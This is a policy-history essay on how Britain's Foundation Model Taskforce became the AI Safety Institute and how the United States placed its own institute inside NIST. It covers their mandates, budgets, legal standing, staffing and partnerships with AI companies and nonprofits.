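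Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, was more concerned with attracting companies. In March 2023 he told the Chancellor, in *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, that Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build foundational AI companies. He passed on industry's view that regulating new digital technologies too early was the greater risk. For AI he recommended a clear policy on copyright and a "sandbox", in which companies could try products on real customers under supervision and with relaxed rules. *HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) covered eight recommendations, none of which was for a body to test models.

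The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then only weeks old, published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March. Ministers left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five broad principles, such as fairness and safety, in their own fields. The principles would not have legal force at first. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator and thought it "premature" to act specifically on foundation models, because rules might discourage innovation and adoption.

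A language model can end up in search engines, medical devices and legal services, so no single regulator is responsible for it. DSIT saw this gap and planned a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including unlikely but extreme ones such as a threat to human existence. It also raised the possibility of a legal duty to report on models above a certain size, measured by the compute used to train them.

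The department decided to start this central work in a unit inside government and consider later whether an independent body would be more effective. Ministers made much the same choice for the Taskforce, but in March they had not yet connected the Taskforce with monitoring risk. The white paper mentions it only as a way to build British capability in foundation models and gain the benefits.

### The original brief

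The UK government first announced the Taskforce in its *Integrated Review Refresh*, a foreign and security strategy published earlier in March. The announcement appears in a chapter on strategic advantage, alongside plans for semiconductors, quantum technology and trade, and does not mention safety. The Taskforce, a group of experts from government and industry, would report to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, advise ministers, and advance Britain's "sovereign capability" in foundation models, roughly the ability to develop and use them without depending on other countries.

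On 24 April ministers announced £100 million for the unit, which they had named the Foundation Model Taskforce. They set out three aims in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*:

- **National capability.** The Taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models, and help direct about £900 million that the government had already promised for computing.
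- **Public services.** It would pay for public bodies to buy and try the technology, with the first pilots expected within six months.
- **Safety.** It would work with industry to make the models safe and reliable, and make Britain a "global standard bearer for AI safety".

Ministers argued for safety largely on commercial grounds. They expected people and businesses to adopt AI more readily if they trusted it, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, put more emphasis on safety than the rest of the announcement did. She called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop and promised that the Taskforce would put them first.

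These aims need different people. Investing in computing takes financiers and engineers, buying software for hospitals takes procurement officials, and testing models for danger takes researchers. The aims can also conflict, because a team that has just persuaded the health service to adopt a model has a reason to hope that its own tests of the model go well.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

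Ministers modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had obtained Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it in 2020 and reported to the Prime Minister. Her team ordered several candidate vaccines before trials had shown which would work.

Ministers understandably wanted to repeat the vaccine team's approach. AI was changing quickly, the government had few experts of its own, and the team had shown that outsiders with the Prime Minister's support could get things done. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the new unit would have the same "agility and delegated authority", so that its chair could make decisions quickly. Ministers also copied the staffing, putting an investor in charge of a mix of officials and people from industry.

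The two teams resembled each other more than their jobs did. The vaccine team had to get enough doses of a working vaccine, and anyone could check whether it had. Blair and Hague noted in June that the AI unit had no single goal like this. Testing AI models also has no end point, because developers keep releasing new ones.

The vaccine team also had bargaining power, because manufacturers wanted its orders. An AI testing team needs companies to show it unreleased models, but has much less to offer them in return. The comparison suited the Taskforce's original brief better, since a unit that bought AI for public services would at least have been a customer. As ministers moved the Taskforce towards safety, its work had less in common with the buying that the vaccine team had done well.

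The most important difference was regulation. Britain's medicines regulator, which was separate from the vaccine team, decided whether a vaccine was safe enough to use and could refuse it. Nobody in Britain had that power over frontier models, so the AI unit would be looking for dangers without a regulator to act on what it found.

### The turn to safety

The change of direction came between May and September. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), links it to growing alarm about AI among researchers and executives. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed the risk that AI could end humanity, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. At the end of the month all three signed a public statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear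 war. In June Sunak announced that Britain would hold an AI safety summit in the autumn.

On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. In March he had signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he had written that people could still slow the race towards human-level AI. Sunak therefore probably did not choose him mainly to speed up British model-building. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

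The UK government wanted the Taskforce to produce "cutting-edge safety research" in time for the November summit. This deadline probably changed the unit's priorities as much as the choice of chair did. Ministers wanted to impress the foreign leaders who would attend, and the leading companies had just promised access to their models. The Taskforce was still expected to build national capability, but it could not deliver a new British model or a reformed hospital system before the summit.

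The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risks from the most advanced AI, such as cyberattacks and biological threats. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in a speech the following month.

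Hogarth also announced an advisory board that included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The only sign of the public-service brief was the appointment of Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, to advise on how people use AI in medicine and elsewhere.

### A start-up under Treasury rules

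Hogarth called the Taskforce "a start-up inside government". In law it was part of DSIT and had no separate existence. A note at the end of his report explains the arrangements:

- The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends its money.
- DSIT ministers were accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce's work.
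- Its spending went into the department's accounts, and the Treasury controlled it as it controlled the department's other spending.
- Its appointees had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest, and the usual rules on the jobs that people may take after leaving government.
- Hogarth, as chair, reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary.

The Taskforce had much less freedom than the promise of "delegated authority" had suggested. Blair and Hague had wanted the Treasury to waive its usual demand for proof of what spending will achieve, but the Taskforce stayed under the normal controls. Hogarth could ask the Prime Minister to remove an obstacle, but the permanent secretary was still accountable for the spending.

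The unit's speed depended heavily on Sunak's interest. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office, and the data science team at 10 Downing Street helped with computing. A chair who reports to two people can go to the more powerful one when the department is slow, but may be exposed under a prime minister with other priorities, because no law sets the unit's duties or funding.

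This form also made changes easy. Ministers could turn a unit for national capability into one for safety research without a bill, and they told Parliament about the £100 million and the new name in a written statement.

### The launch at Bletchley Park

The government confirmed the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park, and divided up the Taskforce's brief. The institute took over safety research and evaluations. The department kept the policy work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023).

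This mostly solved the problem of one team both promoting AI and checking it for danger, but the same secretary of state still oversaw both the institute and the officials promoting AI.

Hogarth stayed on as chair, the advisory board also stayed, and the department began looking for a chief executive. Ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is a modest aim for a safety institute, because it could fulfil the mission by warning ministers in good time about a dangerous model, even if the developer released the model anyway.

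#### What the institute was to do

The institute's three functions were testing, safety research and information exchange. Downing Street and DSIT wanted it to test models before and after release.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested that the institute's research might develop ways to verify whether an AI system complied with British or foreign rules, and methods for letting the public take part in decisions about how developers train models. The institute could also pursue promising routes to safer AI that other researchers had neglected, or fund others to do so.

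The department's ideas for exchanging information included a clear way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems already in use. They also included a process for companies to disclose information about their systems to the bodies responsible for public safety, in areas where no regulator already had such a process. The institute would also pass what it learned to DSIT's new central risk team and share test results with other countries where a model was due for release. It would provide the staff for an international report on the science of AI safety, led by Bengio. All the information-sharing channels were to be voluntary.

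#### Why it was not a regulator

The founding paper says that the institute is not a regulator and "will not determine government regulation". Ministers would make the rules, using the institute's evidence. In his October speech to the Royal Society, Sunak had explained why he wanted testing to come before regulation. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

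Peter Kyle, the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, replied that Sunak could not warn of risks that might end the country's way of life and then decline to act quickly. He wanted binding requirements for the companies building powerful AI. Sunak's argument is good against detailed technical rules, which could have been out of date within a year. It is weaker against a simple duty to let the institute test new models, because a government can require a developer to hand over a model for testing without understanding how it works.

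The summit produced an agreement between governments and developers to test new models together, but it did not create a legal duty to do so. Gill wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, for the London think tank the Institute for Government, that the announcements, including the permanent institute, were near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. He also thought that British influence might already have peaked, because the United States and Europe could soon make voluntary testing a legal requirement and most of the leading companies were American.

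### The budget then and now

The £100 million of April 2023 was start-up money for the entire original brief, including infrastructure and procurement. When the institute was launched, the government promised to fund it each year at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. This condition left a future government free to reduce the sum.

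| Period or date | Money for the Taskforce or the institute |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million to start the Taskforce |
| 2025–26 | £66 million |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million |

The annual figures come from DSIT's research spending plans. They show a cut of about 9% after 2025–26, then four years at the same cash amount, which would buy less each year as prices rose. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, and was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plans.

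The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the extra £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute receives all of it by 2030, its funding for the four years will rise by half, to an average of £90 million a year.

The same package contains £100 million of government money for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models.

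### A laboratory or a regulator instead

Ministers could have founded a laboratory outside the department, with its own charter and board, or a regulator with legal powers. Either would have been slower to start. Ritchie and colleagues' account of online safety gives an idea of the delay. The government proposed a new regulator for online harms in April 2019 and later decided to give the work to Ofcom, the existing communications regulator. The bill was still not law in March 2023, when ministers announced the AI taskforce. If they had waited for a law on AI, they would probably have had no testing team to present at Bletchley Park.

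The unit does seem to have worked quickly once it existed. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark of Anthropic, who told a journalist that Britain had built an institute that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Clark is not neutral, since he had argued for such a body and his company benefits from good relations with it. But Anthropic gives the institute models to test and can see how soon the tests begin. A chartered laboratory might have caught up later, since freedom from civil service rules would have helped it hire and buy equipment.

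Which form would make the institute more independent depends on whether the concern is ministers or AI companies. Civil Service World described the institute in 2025 as a directorate of a government department, so it is not independent of ministers, who set its priorities and also want AI companies to invest in Britain. A laboratory with its own board could more easily publish a result that embarrassed the government. But it would need the companies' goodwill as much as the institute does, unless Parliament also gave it a right of access to their models. A regulator could demand a model and penalise a developer that refused.

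Being inside the state gives the institute easier contact with the intelligence agencies. A chartered laboratory could also have obtained secret knowledge about weapons, but it would have had to negotiate security arrangements that a government unit largely inherits.

The main weakness of the form Britain chose is its lack of permanence. Sunak's ministers called the institute permanent, but they had created it by ministerial decision, which their successors could reverse the same way. They also accepted that voluntary arrangements might not last. In February 2024 they predicted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable AI systems, but said existing regulators were enough for the time being.

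Labour won the election that July after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the press then reported that DSIT was planning a bill. The bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

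Ministers had become less definite by the following summer. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in the written answer *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She made no commitment. In October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025) gave a similar answer in the House of Lords, also headed *AI Security Institute*. In late 2026 the institute was still part of central government and still had direct access to the Prime Minister. On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day.

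The argument about the institute's form has also continued. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked in October whether it was still fit for purpose, and described it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, wants to use the institute as the basis for an independent regulator. This would put legal powers and technical staff in one place. It would also change how companies treat the testers, because a developer that now shows them a flaw informally would instead be showing it to officials who could punish the company.

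Ritchie and colleagues also propose a regulator for the most advanced AI, with flexible rules based on broad principles. If Parliament made the regulator separate from the institute, the institute could keep its informal relations with developers while the regulator dealt with those that refused to cooperate. The two bodies would still have to agree on how much information the institute would share, since companies would be no more candid with it than with the regulator if it passed on everything they said.

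## Choosing a form in the United States, inside the standards agency

The United States put its testers inside NIST, a scientific agency more than 120 years old, while Britain put its own close to the Prime Minister. The American institute therefore started with a respected host, but one that was short of money and had buildings in poor repair.

### The case for NIST

Jack Clark of Anthropic testified to the US Senate in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release and ten months before his essay on the British Taskforce. In his testimony, *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage* (Clark, 2022), he recommended that the government support the testing of AI systems through NIST, both before and after their release. He argued that developers do not always know what their systems can do. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, for example,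 outside users discovered that it could do some basic computer programming.

Clark also pointed to the Gender Shades project, after which NIST began measuring how facial recognition systems performed for different groups of people. He suggested that NIST send teams to learn where companies and universities most needed new tests, and then write those tests. For senators worried about China, he added that Huawei had published its own version of GPT-3 within a year of OpenAI's paper, and that the United States could not know whether it was ahead without good measurements.

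Seven months later, in a memo to Congress titled *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), Anthropic asked for $15 million more for NIST's AI programmes than they had received in 2023. It also asked for 22 more posts, which would have doubled the staff working on AI. NIST had requested $5 million of this money and about half of the posts. Anthropic had reviewed NIST's past budget requests and found that Congress had apparently not met one for AI staff in full since the 2020 round. The memo cited Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper for the claim that the government's ability to assess AI had fallen behind.

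The memo proposed a voluntary testbed for language models, based on NIST's long-running tests of facial recognition software. Developers would use it to find risks before releasing a model and to compare their systems with the best available. This went further than the 2021 paper, which had limited governments to products already on sale.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. A voluntary test places little burden on a developer, and a good result from a trusted agency helps sell its product. The company's accompanying post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (Anthropic, 2023), listed a market for certified systems among the benefits. But the request was modest and specific, and Congress could have granted it through the ordinary budget.

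### Licences and other rivals

In April 2023, others were calling for a new federal agency to regulate AI, for laws across several countries, or for a pause in development. Anthropic saw merit in these ideas but called more funding for NIST "shovel ready". Clark told VentureBeat that the country could do this at once and that it "doesn't require anything too wild". In a June submission to another part of the Commerce Department, Anthropic (2023) stated that there was no robust and comprehensive process for evaluating advanced AI.

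The White House had asked the public for advice on national AI priorities. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues at GovAI (2023) recommended legally requiring frontier developers to assess their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine those models, meet cybersecurity standards and report large training runs. They thought that releasing or even developing a frontier model might eventually need a licence, but were unsure whether the next generation of models would justify it.

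The GovAI researchers suggested starting with a voluntary pilot like the one Mulani and Whittlestone had designed for Britain. Developers might also give "a state actor" direct access to a model shortly before release. The researchers did not say which agency this should be. They mentioned NIST for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that could be adapted for frontier developers.

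Unlike a NIST testbed, a licensing agency could have blocked the release of a dangerous model. But it would have needed an act of Congress, tests reliable enough to decide who got a licence, and a legal definition of a frontier model, which Schuett and colleagues admitted would be hard to write. Someone who favoured licences could therefore still support building up NIST first, as could a company that hoped licences would never be required.

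### What the executive order told NIST to do

President Biden acted without waiting for Congress. On 30 October 2023 he signed a long order on AI, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It gave NIST 270 days to do several jobs:

- write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content
- extend its guidance on secure software to cover generative AI and powerful general-purpose models
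- begin work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- write guidelines to help developers "red-team" their models, which means attacking a system to find its flaws
- help to provide test environments, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

Nearly all of this work was meant to help other people test models. Biden did not tell NIST to examine companies' unreleased models itself, and the part of the order assigning this work does not mention an institute. He asked the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, to build tools for judging whether a model's output could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

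Biden gave the compulsory part of the order to the Commerce Department as a whole. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, he told the department to make companies report on their most powerful models. They would have to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their red-team tests. These reports resembled those Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted British companies to make voluntarily.

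Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, enough to reach the main threshold for models in about 12 days at full speed.

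Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained in an interview at a Washington think tank that the duty was aimed at the next generation of models (*The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, CSIS, 2024). Most models then on the market had used up to about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, not the institute, held the legal power to collect the reports, and it had not finished its rules by the end of July 2024.

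Kelly said the institute would not limit itself to models above the threshold, because smaller ones were improving quickly too. This was sensible, since a model's danger depends on what it can do. But it meant the institute might want to examine a model whose developer had no duty to report anything.

### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order and a day before Britain confirmed its own. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the department said the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Its listed tasks were closer to NIST's traditional work. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and for identifying AI-generated content, and would provide places where researchers could study new risks.

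Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the Bletchley Park summit that day. Rappler reported that she promised a formal partnership with the British institute and told the companies and academics in her audience that she would be asking for their help, saying, "We can't do it alone."

The Commerce Department set up the institute inside an existing agency to help carry out President Biden's order. It did so by its own decision, without an act of Congress. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that this did not undo the institute's creation. A later commerce secretary could still change the institute's work or close it without a new law from Congress.

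### What NIST offered

NIST had measurement scientists and a long record of working with industry. Kelly said this let the institute combine three jobs that governments usually separate: testing models, writing guidance and doing basic research. Researchers still could not explain many of AI models' outputs, so testers could not simply apply an established method. Kelly wanted each job to inform the other two, and expected to revise the guidance often.

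As with the British institute, the lack of enforcement power made it easier for developers to be candid. Kelly argued that companies had "a real incentive to get this right", because an accident would make customers less willing to adopt AI. When her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government then needed its own testers, she answered that the stakes were high, that the government had unique knowledge of national security threats, and that laboratories and nonprofits were producing different standards when the field needed a single good one.

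The commercial incentive is strongest where a fault harms the customer. A bank will stop paying for a chatbot that gives its clients wrong balances, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Companies cannot count on customers to reward them for preventing that, so her point about national security is the better argument for a state tester.

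Placing the institute inside NIST also helped politically. "There's a lot of Republicans who are fans of NIST," the policy analyst Dean Ball said in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, and he thought the same was true of Democrats. He had also observed that many Republicans distrusted the AI safety movement, seeing it as a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship by technology companies. An institute inside NIST was easier for them to accept than a new AI safety agency would have been.

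### What NIST lacked

NIST took on the new work just as its budget fell. In May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that the agency had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and young researchers, and reduced some programmes, according to *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (Taylor, 2024). The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, praised the agency's work on AI but worried that the added duties would take attention from its core programmes.

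NIST's buildings were in bad condition too. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found frequent power failures and water leaks. According to FYI, a science policy news service, power cuts had destroyed an electron microscope worth $6 million, and leaks had ruined another worth $2.5 million. Physics World reported that the committee supported a NIST plan for an extra $300 million to $400 million a year over a decade, and thought the agency would need a further $120 million to $150 million a year to stop the decay. The institute worked from "moldy offices in Maryland and Colorado", according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

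Building leaks matter less for AI testing than for work with microscopes, because AI testers can do much of their work on rented computers. Getting access to secret knowledge was a harder problem for the institute, because NIST is a civilian agency and the government's experts on weapons and cyberattacks work elsewhere. Kelly planned to draw on the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber skills, and on the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services for biology. The British institute had closer ties to its country's intelligence agencies.

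NIST also had few people who had built frontier models. Raimondo appointed Kelly, who had helped to write the executive order at the White House, and made the NIST scientist Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* reported. The institute's frontier experience came from outside NIST, through its head of safety, Paul Christiano. He had advised the British Taskforce and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

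### The first budget

Congress had not set aside money for the institute when Raimondo announced it. On 5 January 2024, two Republican and two Democratic senators sent a letter asking for $10 million (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). They understood that NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, set up a joint research centre and support a consortium of outside organisations.

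In March the spending bill provided "up to $10 million". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called this a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The sum was two-thirds of the increase Anthropic had requested a year earlier for all of NIST's AI work. In April the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published a letter supporting NIST's request for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in 2025.

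The institute got a second $10 million in July 2024 from a fund for modernising the government's technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the money mainly by federal agencies' need for a standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, which they lacked. The money was welcome, but it meant the institute also had to serve those agencies. Testing whether a benefits office should buy a chatbot is different from testing whether a frontier model can help make a weapon, and one small team would be responsible for both.

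Published comparisons with the British institute's budget differ. In January 2025 TIME gave the British figure as £100 million, about ten times the American one. The £100 million matches the start-up money for the whole Taskforce, so TIME's comparison probably overstates the difference in annual spending. Allen gave the British budget as £50 million a year, or about $65 million, six and a half times what Congress had provided.

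### The strategy of 2024

Raimondo released the institute's strategy on 21 May 2024, as governments met in Seoul for a second AI summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, she also announced plans for a global network of institutes, which would meet in the San Francisco area, where the American institute had recently opened an office. That office put some of the institute's staff close to the companies whose models they hoped to test.

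The strategy gave testing more weight than the executive order had. Kelly described a plan to build sets of evaluations for a range of risks and run them on new models before release. She could expect cooperation because leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would accept outside testing. Allen recalled wondering at the time who in the government was qualified to do the testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the institute access to their models. In October, a year after the executive order, Biden gave the institute its first explicit instruction to test, in a national security memorandum that covered frontier models and told the institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations, according to TIME.

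On 26 July, the order's deadline, the institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. The draft covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harm from fake images and recordings. It was voluntary, but Allen suggested that it could influence developers through their customers. A bank's chief technology officer, for example, might ask, before buying a model, whether its supplier had followed the recommendations.

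### The consortium

NIST began looking for partners the day after the announcement. It invited any organisation with relevant skills to join a consortium, which NIST (2023) called "a core element" of the institute. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement and contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or space for researchers and meetings. Through the consortium, NIST could get help that it did not have the money to buy.

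The consortium started in February 2024 and had about 280 members by July. Kelly said they included frontier developers, universities, civil society groups, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. The institute had just set up member task forces on biosecurity, safeguards and other subjects. The members would help improve its evaluations and guidance, and she hoped they would then adopt the results.

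The developers in the consortium were therefore helping to shape tests for their own models. This increases the risk of regulatory capture, though the consortium's 280 members also include universities and public-interest groups that can object. Britain had relied more on hiring experts into a single team. Such a team can write a test without consulting the developers whose models it will test, but a consortium can more easily get many organisations to use the same test.

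### The partnership with Britain

The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. The immediate benefit for the Americans was a head start on evaluations. Kelly said her institute had been able to use much of the British work, some of which was public through the Inspect toolkit. The institutes later tested models together. When NIST announced the August agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it said the US institute would work closely with the British one to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

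Britain had more to gain from the partnership over the longer term, although its institute had more staff and money. Most frontier developers are American, and TIME judged that the British government had very little jurisdiction over them. The American government had more power over the companies and might be able to secure access by itself if they stopped cooperating.

Shared methods can also help governments that disagree about how much risk to accept. Allen gave the example of a safety score where the European Union demands a ten and the United States a five. They can keep different limits, but if they measure the score differently, a company has to test its model twice.

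The table compares the institutes as they stood in 2024.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | Decision by ministers | Decision by the Commerce Department, to support a presidential order |
| Money | About £50 million a year | $10 million from Congress for the 2024 fiscal year, and $10 million from the modernisation fund |
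| Staff | Dozens of technical staff by July | NIST scientists, with recruits from universities and AI safety laboratories |

### Attempts to put the institute into law

The $10 million from Congress funded the institute but did not make it permanent in law. Spending bills cover a single year, and this one did not require developers to cooperate with the institute. A law establishing the institute could have fixed its duties and made it harder to close, although Congress would still have had to approve its funding separately.

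Members of Congress proposed such laws in both chambers in 2024. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, two of the senators who had asked for the $10 million, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have authorised the institute within NIST. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, approved it in July. In September the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a NIST centre with a different name to do similar work. Both bills kept the work voluntary, so neither would have created the licensing agency that some people had wanted in 2023. Neither bill had passed the full House or Senate by the end of the year, so the institute still had no law authorising it at the start of 2025, shortly before a new president took office.

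## Staffing the institutes, and the part of nonprofit secondees

When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the Taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. The United States also had few AI experts in government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that the vast majority of American AI security specialists worked outside the civil service, in companies, universities, nonprofits and research centres. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and similar companies employed hundreds of them.

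Both governments therefore took staff on secondment as well as hiring their own. Critics objected that too many of these people came from a small group of organisations that shared funders and had ties to the companies being tested.

### Five ways in

Experts have worked with the two governments on very different terms. The table separates them by who pays and who directs the work.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | Examples |
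|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The government | The government | Nitarshan Rajkumar and Jade Leung in Britain; Paul Christiano in the United States |
| Secondment | The home employer, the government or both | Usually the government | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project |
| Externally funded fellowship | A foundation or nonprofit | The office that hosts the fellow | Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies |
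| Contract or partnership | Usually the government, which pays the organisation | The organisation, within an agreed task | ARC Evals, RAND, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety |
| Advisory seat | Usually the member's main employer | Nobody; the member gives advice | Yoshua Bengio, and Christiano in Britain |

The terms of an appointment affect a person's loyalties. A secondee expects to return to the home employer and has a reason to keep a good relationship with it. A fellow takes instructions from the host office but depends on someone else for a salary. Staff at a partner organisation may design a test without seeing the institute's other work, while an adviser may hear about all of the institute's work without doing any of it.

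Some people fit more than one row. Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on the effects of AI on society, was still chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence when the Taskforce announced she was joining.

### How the British team grew

Hogarth at first measured his team by its combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three in June 2023 to 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. This was an odd measure, because one professor with 15 years' experience counted as much as five researchers with three years each. It also didn't show how many people could write a cyber test or judge an answer about pathogens.

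The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and the institute now reports more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, but probably left out some of the policy and operations staff.

The first recruits included people with experience at Microsoft, DeepMind, and research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human Compatible AI. Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following spring. By then Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield had joined Gal as research directors. Between them, Irving and Summerfield had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there.

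Hogarth said the hardest part of building the Taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government. In the Taskforce's second progress report, he admitted that "we can't compete on compensation" and said the team would compete on its mission instead. The leading companies also offered researchers prestige and the chance to learn from their colleagues.

A 2024 job advertisement from the AI Safety Institute shows how the government stretched its pay rules. It offered a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000. The New York Times reported that by 2026 staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, and that many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

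The British budget could support higher pay. Paying 100 people the maximum of £145,000 would take £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's £66 million a year. Civil service pay rules therefore probably limit salaries more than the budget does. The American institute has $10 million, and paying 50 people the British maximum, about $195,000, would use nearly all of it.

The 2024 post was for 12 to 24 months. Applicants could come on loan from another civil service department or on secondment. Some staff describe their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", the phrase Blair and Hague had used for such postings. Short postings bring in people with recent knowledge of how companies build and test models, but the institute has to keep replacing them, and some will leave for the companies it tests.

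### Secondees, partners and advisers in Britain

In its two progress reports of 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce identified only two people as secondees, Siddarth and Huang. They had founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to direct new technology towards the public good. The Taskforce brought them in to help develop "social evaluations", tests of how models might affect society.

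Most of the other nonprofits were partners whose staff did not move to the Taskforce. ARC Evals, now called METR, had already tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was to help the Taskforce assess the risks of models slightly more capable than those then available. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, was to help connect the Taskforce with other scientists. Hogarth was less specific about Redwood Research and RAND, a large American research organisation, saying the Taskforce would be "engaging with" their teams.

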